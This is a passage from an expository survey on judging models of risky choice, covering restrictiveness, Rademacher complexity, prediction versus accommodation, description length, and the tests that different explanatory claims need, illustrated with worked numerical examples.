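The formulas exclude little, but the distributions from the literature exclude most of what the formulas allow. Prospect theory is then about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete, and neither of the other theories beats it on either measure. Among the fitted formulas, by contrast, more flexibility had gone with better fit. (These scores are not comparable with those of Fudenberg and colleagues, because Einsiedler allows any valuation between the two prizes as a hypothetical pattern and divides by the distance to the most extreme rule.)

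Averaging the errors treats the spread of parameter values as uncertainty about one typical person. If the spread instead reflects real differences between people, a wide distribution may be correct, so Einsiedler also compares the predicted distribution of answers with the actual one. Under this second interpretation, expected utility and disappointment aversion cannot produce as much variation as the participants showed.

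### How restrictiveness relates to generalisation error

A model that can fit anything is at greater risk of overfitting, so restrictiveness should be related to the gap between training and test error. Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, make the connection through Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in machine learning of how well a model can fit pure noise. The researcher labels each of n questions +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, fits the model to the labels and records the average product of label and prediction:

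Rademacher complexity = average over coin tosses of the best achievable (1/n) Σ label × prediction

A model that can produce every pattern of labels has a complexity of 1, and a single fixed rule has a complexity of 0. A rule with one parameter might rank gambles by their appeal and accept those above a cut-off. With two gambles, it can perfectly match three of the four possible patterns, and its complexity is 0.75. With 100 gambles, its complexity is 0.15, so the best cut-off matches about 57% of labels assigned by coin toss. With 10,000 gambles, its complexity is 0.016.

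Ellis and Neff prove that Rademacher complexity is a special case of the quantity on which restrictiveness is based. If the hypothetical patterns are coin tosses and distance is 1 minus the average product above, the average distance from the patterns to the fitted model equals 1 minus the Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity limits how far a model's average error on a sample can differ from its error in the population, for all parameter values at once. In this special case, restrictiveness therefore bounds generalisation error.

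But coin tosses are a poor eligible set for comparing economic theories. As the sample grows, complexity falls to zero for every model of binary choice that excludes at least one pattern of answers on every large enough set of questions, so all such models look fully restrictive. The measure therefore cannot distinguish expected utility from Choquet expected utility, a theory for choices with unknown probabilities that permits everything expected utility does and more.

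An eligible set with economic content can separate expected utility from Choquet expected utility. The two theories get different scores if the set includes patterns that fit only Choquet expected utility. The bound on generalisation error may not hold after this change, but Ellis and Neff give conditions under which a rescaled version of restrictiveness in a finite sample still provides a bound. The measure of distance must be bounded and convex, and both the model and the hypothetical patterns must be monotonic, as when people never value a gamble less because its prizes increase. Prospect theory and the artificial valuation rules satisfy the monotonicity condition, but a model of games may not if a higher payoff can make an action less likely.

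## What counts as an adequate explanation of a dataset

Researchers can agree on a model's fit, held-out score and restrictiveness and still disagree about whether it explains the data, because they have different standards for explanations. Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about those standards long before economists began measuring restrictiveness.

### What a good fit leaves out

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler argued that it is a mistake to believe a theory with free parameters just because it closely fits some data. A reader also needs to know how many outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether any of them was likely to begin with. They knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

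Suppose a theory predicts that more people will take a gamble if its prize doubles from $10 to $20. The theory rules out half of all possible results. An experimenter offers each prize to 100 people, and 40% take the smaller gamble and 45% the larger. The result fits the theory, but the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the data do not rule out a fall in the share of people who take the gamble. If 70% had taken the larger gamble, the data would have firmly ruled out a fall. Even then, the theory's success would be unimpressive, because hardly anybody expected a fall.

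Roberts and Pashler criticised, among other theories, Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe's proposal that teenagers' first sexual experiences spread through contact with experienced peers, much like an infection. Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002 that developing a theory should begin, though not end, with a good fit. The two positions are compatible. A bad fit can rule out a theory, so it makes sense to check the fit early, but a good fit may provide little support.

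A common response to the problem is to report a model's complexity alongside its fit. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model flexibility analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, rejected one such measure, which Veksler, Myers and Gluck had proposed in 2015. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, explains that a model's complexity shows only that a bad fit was possible, whereas a strong test requires that a bad fit was plausible. Vanpaemel's remedy is a "data prior", which states how plausible each outcome is before the researcher takes the data into account.

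In the example, the data prior might assign a probability of 95% to a rise and 5% to a fall. The theory then had only a 5% chance of failing. A rival theory, that larger prizes make people suspicious, predicts a fall. It rules out just as many outcomes but had a 95% chance of failing, so its success would be far more persuasive. However, someone has to choose these probabilities, and a theory's supporters and critics may disagree about them. Restrictiveness has the same problem, because someone has to choose which patterns are eligible.

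### Data used to build a theory

Held-out tests rest on the old idea that a theory gains more support from data it predicts than from data it was built to fit. Philosophers call the second case accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later suggested that the idea appeals to people because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it. Those grounds make the hypothesis credible, regardless of whether it came before the data.

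Most philosophers now define prediction by whether the theorist used the data to build the theory, not by when the data appeared. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the standard example. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but Einstein seemingly did not use it to build the theory, so it counts as a prediction. By the same definition, choices that people made decades ago can serve as test data for a new model if those choices had no influence on the model.

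A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why prediction seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence of results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so a reliable method of predicting coins is now a much better explanation than luck, even if it had seemed a one-in-a-billion possibility beforehand.

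Marc Lange changed Maher's coin-toss example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem about equally credible when they say that the next toss will be tails. The pattern itself gives a reason to expect that result, so it no longer matters much who predicted the earlier tosses and who had already seen them. Prediction therefore seems valuable as a sign of something else, which for Maher is a reliable method and for Lange is a theory whose parts fit together.

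In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) treat an explanation of a dataset as adequate if it does not overfit. They suggest that accommodating data is a defective method only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting. A theorist can fit the noise in a dataset only after seeing the data.

This account also implies that a successful prediction is sometimes weak evidence that the modeller was careful. It is good evidence only if a careless modeller would probably have failed. A careless modeller probably would fail with 10 choices per parameter, as in Stahl's richest model, but with thousands of choices per parameter, almost any fitting method would predict new choices of the same kind well.

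### When the fitting procedure is known

If overfitting is the only concern, a reader who knows exactly how the modeller fitted the data has less need for a prediction. The philosopher Colin Howson gave the example of drawing tickets from an urn many times, replacing each one, to estimate the share of black tickets. If 600 of 1,000 draws are black, the hypothesis that the share is between 57% and 63% comes straight from the data, which support it very well. In a simpler example from Deborah Mayo, a teacher averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class average is that number. The teacher built the hypothesis to fit the scores, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

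A known procedure can still be a bad one. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated pairs at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. Readers can allow for this only if they know about all 100 tests, not just the significant ones.

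If a modeller of human choice fixes a regression before seeing the data, Efron's formula can correct its score for overfitting without any held-out data. Cross-validation combines accommodation and prediction, since the final model is fitted to every observation but its score comes from predicting observations left out of earlier fits. If the modeller has tuned the model informally, testing it on unseen data is the only dependable check.

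John Worrall points out that data used to set a parameter support the resulting version of a theory only if the theory's core has independent support. For example, physicists can use the bands of light and dark in a two-slit experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands support that wavelength if light is a wave, but they do not by themselves support the wave theory. Similarly, a set of choices may show that the probability-weighting parameter γ is 0.61 if rank-dependent utility is correct, but that estimate does not show that people distort probabilities.

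The other problem, which Roger White raised, is that scientists may know every step of their method without knowing how reliable it is. A modeller who uses AIC can describe its penalty for extra parameters exactly and still be unsure whether 50 choices are enough for it to work. A successful forecast is then evidence about the method as well as the model.

Dellsén argues that accommodation can have an advantage over prediction, because nobody can have faked data to support a hypothesis that was only later built to fit them. This matters only where readers have some doubt about the data, and prediction can still have advantages of its own. For most choice experiments, undisclosed tuning seems a more likely problem than fraud.

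### Prediction as the goal of research

Yarkoni and Westfall argue that psychologists should treat prediction as the main goal in many research programmes and explanation as secondary. They say psychology has produced many intricate accounts of mental mechanisms with little or unknown power to predict behaviour, and that well-regarded explanations routinely fail in new samples even when the procedures closely match. They also doubt that behaviour can always be described by a model simple enough for people to understand. When it can't, researchers have to choose between a complex model that predicts well but leaves out known facts about the mind and an elegant one that predicts little. Nobody can tell in advance whether they will face this choice. Yarkoni and Westfall expect that focusing on prediction for a time would eventually improve explanations too.

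Peterson and colleagues' work on risky choice supports that expectation, since the success of their unrestricted network led them to a more readable model in which a gamble's value depends on the alternative. The network did not show why, which may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast choices. But someone who wants to change behaviour has to know what happens when conditions change, and the voting models that matched turnout equally well led to recommended subsidies of 0.13 and 1.43.

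Better prediction is also not always a sign of a truer model, as Stahl's simulations with 50 choices per person showed. Yarkoni and Westfall accept this, citing the statistician Galit Shmueli among others. A short calculation shows how large a sample the truer model needs. Suppose a real cause, measured in standard deviations, shifts people's answers by β per unit, and the answers contain noise with variance σ². Leaving the cause out adds β² to the squared error of a typical prediction. Including it means estimating β from n observations, which adds about σ²/n. So the true model predicts worse until

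n > σ²/β²

With a noise variance of 1 and an effect of 0.1, it takes 100 observations before including the cause improves the forecast. A researcher with 60 observations would do better to leave the cause out of the forecast, but would be wrong to conclude that it has no effect.

### Mechanisms that predict alike

In 2019, the cognitive scientist Danielle Navarro argued instead that one of a theory's most important functions is to direct researchers to new territory, and that understanding how a pattern emerges naturally from a model is often more useful than scoring the model, as Evans (2020) reports in *What factors are most important in finding the best model*. Navarro also warned that people who rely heavily on scores may in effect choose models by their ancillary assumptions, which are details needed to test a theory but not part of its central idea, such as the logit rule in a test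 of prospect theory.

Evans disagrees on all three points. Predictions for new settings help researchers find informative experiments, but the results deserve no more weight than other data about the same process. Evans uses Navarro's example, the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn associations. Its predictions led to many discoveries, but if other models predicted all the known data much better, textbooks should not present it as the best explanation. Visible patterns can show where a model goes wrong, but a researcher who looks only at those patterns ignores the rest of the data. And if a modeller may dismiss any failed assumption as ancillary, no result can count against the theory.

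Research on short-term visual memory offers a test of this dispute. People see several coloured squares and then say whether one of them has changed. All-or-none models assume that a square is either in memory perfectly or not at all, in which case the person guesses. Continuous models assume that every memory is more or less strong. If a square is in memory 60% of the time and the person otherwise guesses "changed" with probability g, the two kinds of "changed" answer have these rates:

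correct detections = 0.6 + 0.4g

false alarms = 0.4g

As people become more willing to answer "changed", these rates follow a straight line, whereas a continuous model produces a curve. The table compares the line with the curve for normally distributed memory strengths, chosen so that the two meet at a false alarm rate of 20%.

| False alarms | Correct detections, all-or-none | Correct detections, continuous |
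|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 12% | 72% | 69% |
| 4% | 64% | 47% |

An experiment in which false alarms stay between 12% and 20% can hardly distinguish between the models. Testing the models on held-out answers would not help, since both would predict them about equally well.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, found this problem in an influential 2008 study that favoured the all-or-none model, and in its replications. In several experiments, the data could not distinguish the models, and the original researchers had not checked assumptions that turned out to be false. When Robinson and colleagues tested those assumptions and focused on informative conditions, the continuous models did better.

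The episode supports Navarro's warning, since unexamined assumptions had determined the original conclusion. But Robinson and colleagues reversed that conclusion by testing the assumptions and comparing the models again, an approach Evans would approve of. Calling an assumption ancillary is reasonable if the researcher then shows that the conclusion holds without it. For a theory of risky choice, that could mean repeating the comparison with a different utility function and noise rule.

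### Explanation as compression

Another standard, the minimum description length principle, combines fit and flexibility in one number. By this standard, a theory explains data to the extent that it shortens their description, after counting the extra length needed to use the theory. Cueva (2026) applies the principle to economic models in *Theory as Data Compression*.

The best code for a record gives short descriptions to results that the model considers probable, and the length is minus the log-likelihood. For five choices between the long shot and the even bet, a coin-toss model needs 5 ln 2, or 3.47. (Dividing by ln 2 turns this into five bits, one per choice.) A model with a free parameter can do better, but only because someone chose the parameter after seeing the record. The person who decodes the message does not know that value, so the description has to pay for it:

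description length = −ln L + ln (sum of the best-fit likelihoods of every possible record)

The last term is the complexity penalty. If a model could fit every possible record perfectly, the sum would equal the number of possible records, and the penalty would cancel any benefit from the fit.

The next table applies this to three models. The first is the coin toss. The second is expected utility with an exponent of 0.88, where only the precision λ is free. This model can predict any probability of choosing the long shot up to one half. The third allows any fixed probability of choosing it.

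| Model | Free parameters | Complexity charge | Total, 3 long shots and 2 even bets | Total, 5 even bets | Total, 5 long shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.81 | 4.28 | 0.81 | 4.28 |
| Any probability | 1 | 1.26 | 4.62 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The coin toss gives the shortest description of the mixed record, even though the last model fits it better. If the person always picks the even bet, both one-parameter models fit perfectly and AIC scores them equally, but expected utility gives the shorter description because it rules out more possible records.

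Cueva shows how much this can matter with two models that have two parameters each. In his version of expected utility, both parameters affect the curvature of utility, so they partly duplicate each other. In the other model, dual theory, people value money linearly but distort probabilities. One parameter sets the shape of the probability weighting curve and the other sets its height. Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of cash values for 50 gambles under each model and counted how often each criterion picked the model that generated the data.

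| True model | AIC | BIC | Five-fold cross-validation | Description length | Complexity charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% | 1.88 |
| Dual theory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 5.12 |

Dual theory can often fit noisy expected-utility data better than expected utility can, and AIC and BIC penalize both models equally. The description-length criterion favors dual theory only if it makes the data about 25 times as probable as expected utility does. Cross-validation does better than AIC but still picks the wrong model in about a third of cases, because expected utility's overlapping parameters are hard to estimate precisely and its predictions become unstable. As in Healy and Park's contests, the true model was always among the candidates, so the 99% figure is probably too high for real people.

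The complexity penalty depends on both the model's formula and the questions in the experiment. If all the gambles have similar payoffs, bending the utility curve hardly changes the predictions, so a model that relies on utility is less flexible there and receives a smaller penalty. A researcher can calculate the penalties before running the experiment to see whether its design would favour one theory. In large samples, the differences between these penalties matter less, and the criterion approaches BIC.

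Compression is also a stricter standard than Selten's measure of predictive success. Suppose a theory allows 20 of 100 possible outcomes and 60% of observations are among them. Selten's score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which looks good. Listing an outcome without any theory takes ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Listing it with the theory takes 4.88 nats on average, which is 6% longer, because the description still has to specify which allowed outcome occurred and spell out the misses. Cueva found the same pattern when reanalyzing an experiment on cooperation. The best theory of this kind had positive predictive success but did not compress the data, while versions that gave each choice a probability did.

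Description length can rank two models when one is more complete and the other more restrictive, which completeness and restrictiveness alone cannot do. But it accounts only for the flexibility of the models as written. A modeller who has tried 24 formulas should also include the information needed to identify the winner, which adds up to ln 24, or 3.18, to the description length. This is possible only if the modeller kept count of the formulas tried. The principle does not assume that any model is true. A model that gives a short description summarises the data well, but people may have made their choices in some other way.

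### How many rules a person's choices need

*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) measures compression without fitting a formula. Seror starts from eight rules like those in his Random Rule Model. Six compare payoffs, for instance by the most likely payoff, the best possible payoff, the most striking contrast between payoffs ("salience") or the smallest possible regret. The other two are the same left and right rules for inattention. A rule can account for a choice if it recommends the option the person took. Seror then assigns each choice to a rule that can account for it, concentrating the choices on as few rules as possible. The index is 1 if a single rule can account for every choice and falls as the choices need more rules.

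| Dataset | People | Average index | Excess over what the left and right rules achieve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition | 686 | 0.545 | 0.028 |
| 2015 competition | 279 | 0.525 | 0.006 |
| Baillon and colleagues' experiment | 139 | 0.597 | 0.015 |

Together, the left and right rules can account for any choice, so only the excess is informative, and it is small. A standard utility model might also produce some of it by accident. Seror therefore fitted such models to each person and simulated choices from them. In the 2018 data, 61.5% of people had an index too high for prospect theory to explain at the 5% level, and 52.9% had one too high for BEAST. These shares depend on which problems each person saw. When Seror resampled the problems as well as the choices, the figure for prospect theory fell to 23%. In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, a model that lets each person judge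 payoffs against a different reference point failed to explain the index for only 1.4% of people.

To see how many rules are necessary, Seror picked the best small set using half of the people and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. Added to the left and right rules, salience alone kept about 40% of the excess. Adding the most likely payoff raised this to 71%, then regret raised it to 82%, and the best possible payoff raised it to 90%. The selection was stable, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of who was in the sample. However, the full excess is only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these four added rules keep 0.025 of it.

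The index also cannot show which rule a person used. Someone who chooses the long shot over the even bet could be following the salience, regret or best-payoff rule, or maximising rank-dependent utility.

### Three claims and the tests they need

Much of the disagreement about standards arises because researchers use "explain" for different claims. Someone who has fitted rank-dependent utility to a group's choices and says the model explains them might mean any of the following.

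| Claim | Example | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes this sample | These people's choices follow the formula more closely than its flexibility alone would produce | Fit to all the data, with a charge for flexibility, such as description length |
| The model predicts new choices | The fitted formula will forecast these people's answers to other gambles | Held-out data of the kind the researcher wants to predict |
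| The model identifies the cause | People take long shots because they overweight small probabilities | An experiment that changes the supposed cause, where rival explanations predict different results |

Suppose people usually choose a 5% chance of $100 over a 50% chance of $10. Rank-dependent utility with the earlier parameters and a precision of 0.5 predicts that they will do so 90% of the time. A person who follows the best-payoff rule but makes an error one time in ten will also choose the 5% chance 90% of the time. Both accounts fit the data equally well, and both will predict held-out repetitions of the same choice, however many there are.

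Now the experimenter cuts the chance of winning $100 from 5% to 1% and changes nothing else. The weighting function gives 1% a weight of 0.055, so the long shot's value drops from 7.57 to 3.18, compared with 3.19 for the even bet. Without refitting, rank-dependent utility now predicts that people will take the long shot half the time. The best-payoff rule still predicts 90%, because $100 is still more than $10.

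If the share fell to a half, that would be strong evidence against the best-payoff rule. It would not show that people distort probabilities, because expected utility also predicts that fewer people will take a gamble when its chance of winning falls. To separate those two theories, the experimenter would need to make other changes for which they predict different results. Support for a proposed cause therefore grows as rival explanations fail, and it is always relative to the rivals that somebody has thought to test.

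Todd and Wolpin held out the treatment group, which comes closer to a causal test than an ordinary random split does, because the government had changed the payments that the model predicted would affect choices.
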